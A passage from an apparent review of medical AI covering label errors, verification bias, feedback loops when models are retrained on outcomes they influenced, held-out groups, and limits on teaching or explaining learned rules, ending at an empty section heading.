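By this formula, 200 biopsied lesions are as useful as about 560 lesions labeled by opinions that are wrong a fifth of the time. The formula assumes a method that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements from a fixed list. Neural networks don't train quite this way, so the multiples are a rough guide. The formula also assumes that every case is equally likely to be mislabeled, but Diochnos notes that experts find some cases harder than others. If they mislabel more than half the cancers of one rare type, more data labeled the same way will only reinforce the model's error of classifying that type as harmless.

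Experiments support the distinction between random and consistent mistakes. Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, put deliberate errors into the labels of 500 heart-ultrasound images and trained a network to outline the heart's chambers and muscle. Consistent errors, such as drawing every outline too small, did more harm than random ones, which did surprisingly little. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, had found the same contrast with brain tumours.

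### Errors copied from the AI

The worst consistent errors for retraining are the model's own. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. To retrain it, a hospital verifies a random 40% of new cases and uses the model's output as the label for the other 60%. Only 6% of the labels are wrong. But the existing model disagrees with just 4% of the labels (a tenth of the verified 40%), while a perfect model would disagree with 6%. Training that minimizes disagreement will therefore favour the existing model over a perfect one, and collecting more cases in the same proportions doesn't help. If the wrong labels were random, they would hardly matter, because a perfect model would still disagree with the fewest labels as long as fewer than half were wrong.

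A reviewer who sees the AI's output first may copy it unintentionally, because of automation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied the case with no reviewer, where an image classifier learns from its own predictions, and found that it learned its own mistakes. Including a minimum number of properly labelled cases in every batch reduced the problem.

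Copied errors are also hard to find afterwards. Software that searches for bad labels commonly looks for cases with a persistently high loss, which are those the model keeps failing to fit. Islam and colleagues compared this method with one that tracks how erratically each case affects the model during training. When part of a structure was missing from the outline, the tracking method found 86% of the bad labels and the loss method found 32%. Those errors were random, however. A label copied from the model fits it perfectly, so the case most likely to look suspicious is the one a clinician corrected. This is a good reason to record the source of every label and include AI-labelled cases in random audits, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) advises. Developers who know which labels are verified can also give them more weight.

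In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of questions about medical risk scores, whose answers GPT-4 had helped to produce. At least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. A newer AI with web search and a calculator recomputed the collection's answers, and the team kept an answer only if at least four of five independent runs agreed. On questions that physicians had answered, a model trained on the recomputed answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher than one trained on the originals. So machine-made labels can improve a model if they come from a better process than the one that made the errors.

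If the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, a model that repeats those mistakes will be scored as correct. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI model. The students' scores rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help when measured against labels from the public collection that also supplied its training data. A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees judged only 27 of the images clear enough to classify. Measured against the panel's labels for those images, the students' scores rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The panel's members often disagreed with each other, so their labels may also be wrong.

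### When only flagged patients have a biopsy

A hospital can copy a model's errors into its records without anyone reviewing a label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The model flags 150 patients, 80 of whom are ill, and only flagged patients have a biopsy.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsy | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

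The model flags 80 of the 100 ill patients, so its sensitivity is 80%. But the hospital knows only about those 80, so sensitivity appears to be 100%. If the hospital records everyone else as healthy, the measured specificity is 92.4%, so close to the true 92.2% that nothing in the records looks wrong. The 20 missed patients are then labeled healthy in the retraining data. They make up only 2% of the labels but a fifth of the ill patients, and each wrong label repeats the model's own mistake. The next version may miss the same kind of patient and again appear to have 100% sensitivity.

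Leaving the 850 patients out of retraining avoids the false labels, but the resulting model can perform worse than chance on untested patients. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models learned to predict which patients would then need a stent or bypass. Their AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, was 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. In patients who had not been tested, the same models predicted deaths and other serious cardiac events within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.48.

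The likely reason is how doctors choose whom to test. An abnormal ECG can be enough reason to test, but a patient with a normal ECG gets the test only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood result, which the models weren't given. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a high risk of disease, and a model may learn to treat it as a bad sign. The untested patients had a different outcome measure, which could account for some of the drop. But the team produced the same reversal in a simulation with a single outcome, even when the scores were perfectly accurate for tested patients.

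Statistical corrections exist for cases where doctors verify some patients in every group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies one to prostate screening. This correction assumes that among patients with the same test result, illness is as common in those who were not verified as in those who were. In the example above, no unflagged patient had a biopsy, so there is no known rate of illness to apply to that group. Even with some biopsies, the assumption fails if doctors chose those patients for reasons missing from the data. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weighting patients by the data available to the model did not prevent the reversal, but weighting them by their true chances of being tested did. Hospitals seldom know those chances unless they set them by choosing patients at random.

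### Checking a random tenth of the rest

Suppose the hospital draws 85 of the 850 unflagged patients by lottery and establishes the truth about each. Each of them stands for ten patients. On average the audit finds 2 who are ill, which gives an estimate of 20 missed patients and a sensitivity of 80/(80 + 20), or 80%. A single audit can land quite far from this:

| Ill patients found among the 85 | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed | Estimated sensitivity |
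|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 10 | 89% |
| 2 | 29% | 20 | 80% |
| 3 | 19% | 30 | 73% |
| 4 | 9% | 40 | 67% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 50 or more | 62% or less |

On average, the estimated number of missed patients is correct and the estimated sensitivity, at 81%, is very close. But about one audit in eight finds no ill patients and leaves the hospital believing its model missed no one. Even if an audit found exactly two, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed would run from 3 to 67, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 54% and 96%. If ten such hospitals pooled their audits, the estimated sensitivity would usually fall between 74% and 87%.

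A hospital can learn more from the same number of checks by giving patients just below the threshold a higher chance of selection, provided it weights each checked patient by one divided by that patient's chance of selection. Very small chances are risky because one patient then carries an enormous weight. Corbin and colleagues saw this problem in a simulation of software that advises doctors against ordering predictable laboratory tests. When doctors complied, the easy cases disappeared from the records, and the model's measured AUROC fell by up to 20% although the model had not changed. Withholding a random 5% of the alerts and counting each of those tests twenty times gave the correct estimate on average, but the estimates became more erratic as the share withheld approached zero.

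The audit can correct the retraining data in the same way. Each of the 150 flagged patients counts once, each of the 85 audited patients counts ten times, and the other 765 are left out. On average this represents all 1,000 patients correctly, but about two people now represent everyone the model missed, and a large network could memorize those two without learning to recognize others. An audit this small is much more useful for detecting that a model misses patients than for training it to find them. To train it, developers need to look for more patients of the same kind.

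How much a hospital can audit depends on what a check involves. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) used expert labels for a random 10% of each batch of cells on pathology slides to decide which of the other AI labels to accept. Up to 70% of cells needed no expert review, and the error rate stayed below the 10% target. A pathologist can check another cell in a moment, but few doctors would biopsy 85 people who seem healthy. Following those patients up is safer but may take months or years, and any treatment they receive in the meantime can alter the outcome.

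## Theory and simulation: models retrained on outcomes they have influenced

A biopsy records a cancer that was already there when the model assessed the patient. Many medical models instead predict something that hasn't happened yet, such as death or kidney failure, and doctors use the prediction to try to prevent it. If they succeed, the hospital records that the patient survived. The hospital has no record of what would have happened without the warning, so retraining on correctly recorded outcomes can make the model worse.

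### How a successful warning disappears from the data

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 30% of whom would die without extra treatment. Because of the flag, doctors give them all the extra treatment, and their death rate falls to 10%, the same as among the patients the model did not flag. The developers then retrain the model on these records, in which patients with the flagged features die no more often than anyone else. The new version therefore estimates their risk at 10% and stops flagging them. Doctors no longer give the next 1,000 such patients the extra treatment, and 300 of them die instead of 100.

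If the developers keep retraining on the latest records alone, the flag comes and goes:

| Version | Risk it learned for these patients | Flag and treatment | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 300 |

This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Keeping the old records only delays the problem. If the alarm threshold is 16% and each round adds 1,000 such patients, the estimated risk falls from 30% to 20%, then 16.7%, then 15%, and the model's fourth version stops flagging them.

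In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this practice naive updating. They compare it to judging the need for flu vaccines from a population that has just been vaccinated, where the risk looks low because of the vaccine. Naive updating is safe if nobody acts on the predictions, for example when a score only tells patients what to expect.

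The swings can shrink over time when doctors adjust the amount of treatment to the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a person whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and for whom the score might settle at about 30%. Suppose doctors give full treatment at a score of 50% and proportionally less below that. The first version gives a score of 50%, so doctors treat fully and the risk falls to 10%. The second version therefore gives a score of 10%, doctors give a fifth of the treatment, and the risk rises to 42%. Later versions lead to risks of 16%, 37% and 20%, and the risk eventually settles near 28%. The model is then accurate, because a score of 28% prompts just enough treatment to leave a risk of 28%, but the patient is worse off than under the first version, when the risk was 10%.

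Liley and colleagues prove that the scores settle only if the risk responds weakly enough to them. If each one-point increase in the score near equilibrium lowers the resulting risk by more than one point, the scores end up alternating between two values. An all-or-nothing flag is an extreme case of such a strong response. Liley and colleagues also show that predictions can get worse from one version to the next even while the developers' statistical methods improve.

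The same distortion can exist before anyone uses a model. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have removed the care that had kept their risk low.

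### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

The opposite loop starts when doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors offer comfort care instead of treatment that could cure the patient. The patient dies, which matches the prediction, and a model retrained on this outcome will probably assign similar patients an even higher risk.

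Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for the patients whom a model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who benefited from it. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

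| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 200 of 500 | 125 of 500 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The new policy causes 75 additional deaths within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises. This happens because the model ranks patients with slow-growing tumours above the others, and withholding treatment has widened the difference in outcomes between the two groups. Anyone monitoring only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

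A falling AUROC can equally be good news. In the first example, treatment brought the flagged patients down to the same death rate as everyone else, so the flag no longer separated those who died from those who lived. Its AUROC fell to 0.5, no better than chance, because it had saved 200 people. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which change means what:

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
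|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a bad forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |

The table holds for a model with a single yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one and whose mix of patients stays the same. Few real hospitals are this simple, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend the table as a way to monitor new models. In their numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

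Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A model is calibrated if, among patients it gives a risk of 30%, about 30% have the outcome. If its warnings lead doctors to treat patients effectively, fewer should have the outcome than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors treated the same people as before, or the changes in treatment had no effect on the patients who got them.

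Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because of a forecast. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is intended to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the score as an example of this practice but don't claim to have measured any harm from it.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the self-fulfilling loop with the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. In the main experiment, they trained a model on 10% of the records and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. They then retrained it on another 70% of the records, batch by batch. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the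 researchers changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died". They left the labels of missed deaths unchanged, assuming those patients would have died even with treatment. The remaining 20% kept their true labels and served as the test set.

Such a loop has a large effect from the start. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 die, and the model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 survivors. If clinicians trust every flag, the new data record 280 deaths instead of 100, and most of them are the model's errors.

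With full trust, the share of survivors that the model flagged kept rising over 50 updates, while its AUROC stayed stable because its ranking of patients hardly changed. The team reset the threshold after each update to keep false alarms at 20%, but they used the altered records, in which many false alarms counted as correct.

A model updated every year did better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated when the labels were true, but worse when the loop altered them. With altered labels, retraining on the past year alone, which earlier work had recommended for keeping up with changes in a hospital, was among the worst methods. Including all the old data slowed the damage, as it does in the arithmetic above.

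False alarms also rose less when the simulated clinicians were sceptical and followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time. Lowering their trust automatically as the model's errors grew helped one type of model but not another. The simulation measured those errors on uncorrupted records, which a real clinician wouldn't have.

The most effective remedy that Adam and colleagues tried was also the most drastic, which was to exclude from the retraining data every patient the model had flagged. It did almost as well as removing exactly the false labels, which gave the best possible result. Removing only the flagged cases about which the model was least confident did worse than removing cases at random. However, excluding flagged patients improved the AUROC on these data even without a feedback loop, so the method may work less well elsewhere. Excluding them also means that the only new deaths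 the model can learn from are those it failed to flag.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. At full trust, every patient the model wrongly predicts will die does die. In reality, some patients would survive a wrong prediction, and in many hospitals a high predicted risk leads to more treatment. The simulation shows how errors would build up if predictions regularly caused deaths, but not how often they do. The same four researchers used the term "error amplification" in the title of a 2022 follow-up paper. *MLHOps* (2023), a survey of how to run medical models after launch, warns of the same process and advises developers to consider it when choosing a model's complexity and alarm threshold.

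A larger simulation from 2023, by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, studied the loop in which treatment works. It used 130,000 intensive-care admissions and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives these results:

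| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | Model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney model, then trains a new mortality model | Mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the second scenario, the mortality model performs worse even though nobody has used it yet. If kidney alerts lead doctors to save some very ill patients, the records will include people who looked close to death but survived. A model trained on these records is worse at distinguishing patients who will die from those who will survive, so it raises more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. A hospital could therefore spoil the data for one model by using another, even if different companies made the two models.

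The ranges are wide, probably because the damage depends on how often clinicians act on an alert and how well the treatment works. Vaid and colleagues had to assume values for both. HealthDay (2023) reports that they found no updating method that worked in every situation. The two simulations are also not fully independent. *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023) reports that some of Vaid's data came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. All of Adam's data came from the same hospital.

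### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

One remedy is to record which patients received treatment and estimate how they would have fared without it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, developed a way to do this when checking a model's performance. They first simulated doctors treating some of the patients flagged by a published model. The model's measured AUROC fell as doctors treated more often and as the treatment worked better, although the model had not changed. In a second set of simulations, the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points. The measured sensitivity was then off by about 40% of its true value, and the share of flagged patients who had the outcome was off by about 65%.

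Their correction adds the prevented outcomes back in. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged patients, suppose there are also 9,000 unflagged patients, of whom 900 die. Without treatment, 300 of 1,200 deaths would have been among flagged patients, a sensitivity of 25%. With treatment, flagged patients account for only 100 of 1,000 recorded deaths, or 10%. If the hospital knows that treatment lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points, it can add back 200 deaths and recover the true 25%. If it wrongly believes the effect is 10 points, it adds back 100 and gets 18%.

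So the corrected figures are only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. In the simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. In a hospital, the estimate usually comes from records of patients whose doctors chose whether to treat them. Such an estimate is valid only if the records include every important reason for that choice, and no statistical test can confirm that they do. The method also assumes that the model affects doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient.

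For retraining, van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option. They show that adding treatment to an ordinary model as one more feature is not enough. A New Zealand model for heart disease and stroke gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the medication answer to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but that doesn't mean she should stop taking it. People on the medication probably had other health problems that the model leaves out, such as a history of high blood pressure. Training only on people who don't take the medication would give about the same misleading 11%.

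A proper estimate requires data on when each treatment started and stopped, and on anything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Randomized trials avoid much of this difficulty because they assign treatment at random, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients.

### Keeping some patients outside the loop

A hospital can observe untreated risk directly by choosing some patients at random and not calculating a score for them. Their doctors give the usual care, and developers retrain the model on this held-out group alone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Women in the held-out group would have no score at their first scan and receive the best care available without one. Developers cannot replace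 this group with women who had a score but went untreated.

The held-out group has to be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it loses the benefit of the score. In the example of 10,000 patients, holding out a random tenth would include about 100 whom the model would have flagged, and 30 of them would die instead of 10. The 95% confidence interval for their risk would run from 21% to 40%, clearly above the 10% risk of other patients. Holding out 2% would lead to 4 extra deaths instead of 20, but the interval would run from 12% to 54%.

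Naive updating causes 200 extra deaths in every other round, so a held-out group is far better in this example. Keeping the first version would be better still, because nothing about the patients or their care has changed. A held-out group is justified only when the untreated risk changes over time, making an old model out of date. This does happen. ACP Internist mentions a hospital that temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, when changes in the data had altered the pattern of alerts.

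Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, since a biased model harms the whole population and a held-out group confines the harm to a few. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm under their method can grow with the population to the power of two-thirds. A population eight times as large would then have about four times the harm, whereas the harm from a lasting bias grows in proportion to the number of patients. The argument is strong for total harm but less persuasive to a doctor with a patient in the held-out group, particularly once the score has become part of standard care, when Ansari and colleagues think the ethical objection is most serious.

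A hospital can also calculate every score but hide a random share of the alerts, as Corbin and colleagues did in their simulation of laboratory tests. It can hide fewer alerts at the risk levels where missing one would be most dangerous. Patients whose alerts are hidden could still be harmed. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept randomization at all, because a system that responded differently to two similar patients could lose clinicians' trust.

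Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomize clinicians, giving some access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. This tests directly whether the model helps patients, which measuring its accuracy cannot do, and the clinicians without access also provide records that the model has not influenced. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so such a trial needs many clinicians.

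Liley and colleagues also suggest fixing in advance which treatment each score leads to. Developers would then know how the model had changed each patient's care and could account for it. However, doctors would lose some discretion, and regulators might consider the treatment protocol part of the device.

### Whether these loops occur in hospitals

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in healthcare, although researchers had described them in predictive policing. In the simulations by Adam, Vaid and Ansari, the researchers decided how clinicians would respond, so these aren't observations of a loop in healthcare either. They show that a loop can do serious damage under plausible conditions, and sometimes under extreme ones, but not how many hospital models are in one.

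Few such loops may exist for now, since a loop can form only after a model is retrained. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that models in clinical use often lack any plan for updating. Loops would also be hard to detect, because a fall in a model's AUROC could mean that the patients have changed or that the treatment is working, and a hospital cannot tell which from outcomes alone. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track every person affected by a model's predictions. A useful record for retraining would include whether the clinician saw the output and what treatment followed.

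## Theory: when a learned rule is too complex to teach

Even a model trained only on verified cases, outside any feedback loop, may have a decision rule too complicated to teach to clinicians. People who say that a model "cannot be explained" may mean that no short rule matches it, that a short rule exists but nobody has found it, or that the rule is known but people cannot apply it, for example because it depends on a colour difference too slight to see. Theorists have mostly argued for the first of these, but their results are often weaker than they appear.

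### How many examples a rule needs

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) measures how hard a rule is to teach by counting examples. A teacher who knows the rule chooses the examples and gives the right answer for each. The learner knows which class of rules to expect and may settle on any rule in that class that fits the examples so far. The teacher has finished when only one rule in the class fits. The teaching dimension of a class is the fewest examples with which a teacher can teach its hardest rule.

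Suppose a blood test gives whole numbers, and everyone at or above some cut-off is ill. If the cut-off is 40, a teacher can show where it lies with just two patients, a healthy one at 39 and an ill one at 40. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, compares this with learning from random patients, where cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many cases.

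Now suppose that patients are ill if they have fever, a stiff neck and confusion, and that seven other findings don't matter. The teacher first shows an ill patient with those three findings and none of the others, which proves that none of the others is necessary. Next come three healthy patients, each of whom lacks one of the three findings. Each of these proves that the missing finding is necessary. That makes four examples, or r + 1 for a rule with r findings. Other kinds of rule take more:

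| What the learner knows about the rule | Examples needed | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| It is a cut-off on one measurement | 2 | 2 |
| All of r findings must be present | r + 1 | 4 for three findings |
| Each of r findings must be present or absent, as specified | r + 2 | 5 for three findings |
| Each of d measurements must lie in a certain range | 2d + 2 | 10 for four measurements |
| It is a checklist of n findings, and the first one present decides the answer | at most 2n − 1 | at most 39 for twenty findings |
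| Nothing, except that it depends on n findings | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 for twenty findings |

The last row follows from the definition. Twenty yes-or-no findings can occur in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the rule could be anything, knowing the answer for one combination doesn't help predict any other, so the teacher has to show every one. At one a minute for eight hours a day, this would take about six years. Tolerating some errors doesn't help much. A learner who guesses on the combinations she hasn't seen gets about half of those right, so she still has to see 80% of all combinations to get her error rate down to 10%.

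Real doctors have prior beliefs, however, and the number of examples they need depends heavily on those beliefs. Goldman and Kearns give an example that can be adapted to medicine. A doctor believes that at most one of the 1,048,576 combinations signals a certain disease. If one does, the teacher only has to show her that combination. But if none does, the teacher has to show her all of them, because any combination left out could be the exception. The teacher needs all these examples even though the rule is very simple and could be stated in one sentence.

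The teaching dimension measures how hard it is to teach a rule to a particular kind of learner using only examples, not how complicated the rule is. A statement in words can replace a huge number of examples by excluding whole kinds of rule at once. For some hard-to-teach rules, Goldman and Kearns also suggest teaching an easier rule first and then listing the cases where the two differ.

### Why most possible rules have no short description

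If a rule can be taught with words instead of examples, the next limit is how many words it needs. One yes-or-no finding divides patients into two groups. A rule can classify each group as ill or healthy, so there are four possible rules. Two findings allow 16 rules, three allow 256, and k findings allow 2 to the power of 2ᵏ. For twenty findings, the number of possible rules has 315,653 digits.

There are far fewer short descriptions than rules. A computer stores any description as a string of bits (zeros and ones), and Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that there are only 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most L bits. A complete table of answers for twenty findings takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each combination of findings. Fewer than one rule in 500 therefore has a description at least ten bits shorter than the table. A different notation would change which rules have short descriptions,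 but the number of short strings would stay the same.

A rule's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For almost every possible rule, that program is about as long as the full table of the rule's outputs.

### Why a trained model may still have one

The counting argument applies to a rule drawn at random from all possible rules. A model that does well on new patients cannot have learned such a rule, because a random rule's answers for old patients don't help predict its answers for new ones.

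Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using rules on seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 combinations. They gave each learner the answers for 64 combinations and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such set of answers, and picking one at random did no better than chance. Neural networks did much better when the true rule was simple, because they are strongly biased towards simple rules, but they also did badly when it was very complex. Even when this bias was deliberately weakened, a network with random parameters was about 10²⁵ times as likely to produce one of the simplest rules as an average one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported this bias.

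This is good evidence that successful models are far from random, but a person may need something much simpler. Seven inputs are also very few compared with the number in a photograph. A rule for diagnosing photographs could be far shorter than a table listing the answer for every possible photograph and still be much too long for a person to learn.

We also can't judge from a model's size whether its rule is too complex to teach. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that seven billion parameters take up 56 billion bits at 8 bits each. Someone who read day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. Nobody could understand such a model by reading its parameters, but their number only sets an upper limit on the rule's complexity. For example, a developer could train a network with millions of parameters to recognize blood results of 40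 or more. If the training worked perfectly, "ill at 40 or above" would completely describe what the network does.

No program can compute the length of every rule's shortest description, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short description proves that a rule is simple, but one may exist even if nobody has found it.

### What a simpler explanation leaves out

If a model's shortest exact description is too long for a person to use, any explanation short enough to use must disagree with the model about at least one possible patient. Rao proves this by contradiction. An explanation that agreed with the model about every possible patient would be an exact description of the model, yet shorter than the shortest one.

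The proof doesn't show how often a short rule would disagree with the model. For example, a model could flag every patient with fever and a stiff neck, but do the opposite for 50 of the 1,048,576 combinations of findings. Listing those exceptions takes about 1,000 bits, but a one-line rule that omits them still matches the model on 99.995% of combinations.

A random rule is the opposite extreme. Rao's argument shows that for almost all random rules, an explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table's length in bits will be wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao states this for explanations nearly as long as the table, but that cannot be right, because an explanation could list the answers for 60% of the combinations, label the rest healthy, and be wrong on only about 20% of all combinations.

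Rao also argues that explanations get longer very quickly as the number of measurements grows. One way to describe a risk that varies smoothly is to divide each measurement into ten steps and give the risk for every cell of the resulting grid. Three measurements make 1,000 cells, and twenty make 10²⁰. This growth is unavoidable only for smooth rules that are irregular, though Rao presents it as unavoidable for all smooth rules. For example, a risk score that adds up twenty measurements varies smoothly but can be described in one line.

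Real patients also fill only a small part of the grid, because many measurements rise and fall together. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 measurements may vary in only about ten independent ways. That makes the grid far smaller, but with ten steps for each, it still has ten billion cells. Explaining the model only for patients similar to one person can be easier still, but a doctor may learn little from it about her next patient.

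Suzuki and Wang bring the model's performance into the trade-off. They consider an explanation so faithful that a computer could work out the model's probabilities from it. Let Q be the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that on average:

−log₂ Q + length of the explanation ≥ length of the shortest description of the right answer

The first term is the number of extra bits needed to pick out the right answer once the model's probabilities are known. It is 3 bits if Q is 1/8, and close to zero if the model is nearly certain and correct. The explanation and the extra bits together describe the right answer, so their combined length cannot be less than that of its shortest description. If the right answers are complex and the model is good, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang therefore recommend giving up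 complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem covers explanations of any form, while the earlier impossibility theorems they cite cover only particular methods, such as those that score the influence of each input.

However, the theorem's inequality sets no useful minimum on the length of an explanation for a simple diagnosis, because an answer such as "cancer" or "benign" takes only one bit to write down. The theorem matters more for a model that writes whole reports. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, though those are the ones clinicians would use.

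An explanation with high fidelity may contain nothing new for a clinician. Suppose a doctor and a model agree on 950 of 1,000 patients, and the model is right about 40 of the other 50. A description of the doctor's own habits would match the model on 95% of patients. It would be short and easy to understand but leave out everything she could have learned from the model. An explanation meant for teaching has to match the model on the 50 patients where they disagree, and a fidelity score averaged over all patients may not show whether it does.

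### How many variables a person can consider together

Some rules are short enough to write down but too hard to apply in one's head. Halford and colleagues, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. For example, a drug might work better than a placebo only in younger women. People have to consider treatment, sex and age together because they can't easily break the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly when the number of variables rose from three to four. With five variables, people did no better than chance.

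In a statement, the University of Queensland (2005) adds that people became less confident as the problems got harder. It warns that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A doctor applying a complicated rule could do the same, particularly when short of time.

This limit applies only to variables that a person must consider together. A doctor can answer the five questions in Feng and colleagues' rule for brain injury one at a time and add up the points. A written table can also help when findings interact. Five yes-or-no findings need 32 rows, which a doctor could carry in her pocket, but twenty would need more than a million.

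A rule can also be almost impossible to discover and still be easy to use. Suppose patients are ill whenever an odd number of twenty findings are present, and each finding is independently as likely to be present as absent. A doctor who knew nineteen of the findings could still only guess whether the patient was ill. She would probably never notice the pattern in her own cases, but if someone told her the rule, she could apply it by counting. If she knew only that patients are ill when an odd number of findings from some unknown set are present, a result by Goldman and Kearns implies that twenty well-chosen examples would be enough to teach her which findings are in the set.

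New concepts, such as MYCIN's "compromised host", can also make rules shorter. Suppose six conditions can weaken a patient's defences, and ten rules apply only to such patients. Without the term, each rule would have to list all six conditions, making 60 mentions in total. The term replaces these with one definition that lists the conditions and one mention in each rule. A doctor who already knows the concept doesn't need the definition and can treat the six conditions as one variable.

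An AI system may have found a useful grouping of patients that medicine has no word for yet. Its rule would seem too long to teach in the existing vocabulary, but might become manageable once the grouping had a name and doctors had learned to recognize it. This wouldn't work for a truly random rule, because the definitions of the new terms would be as long as the lookup table they replaced.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

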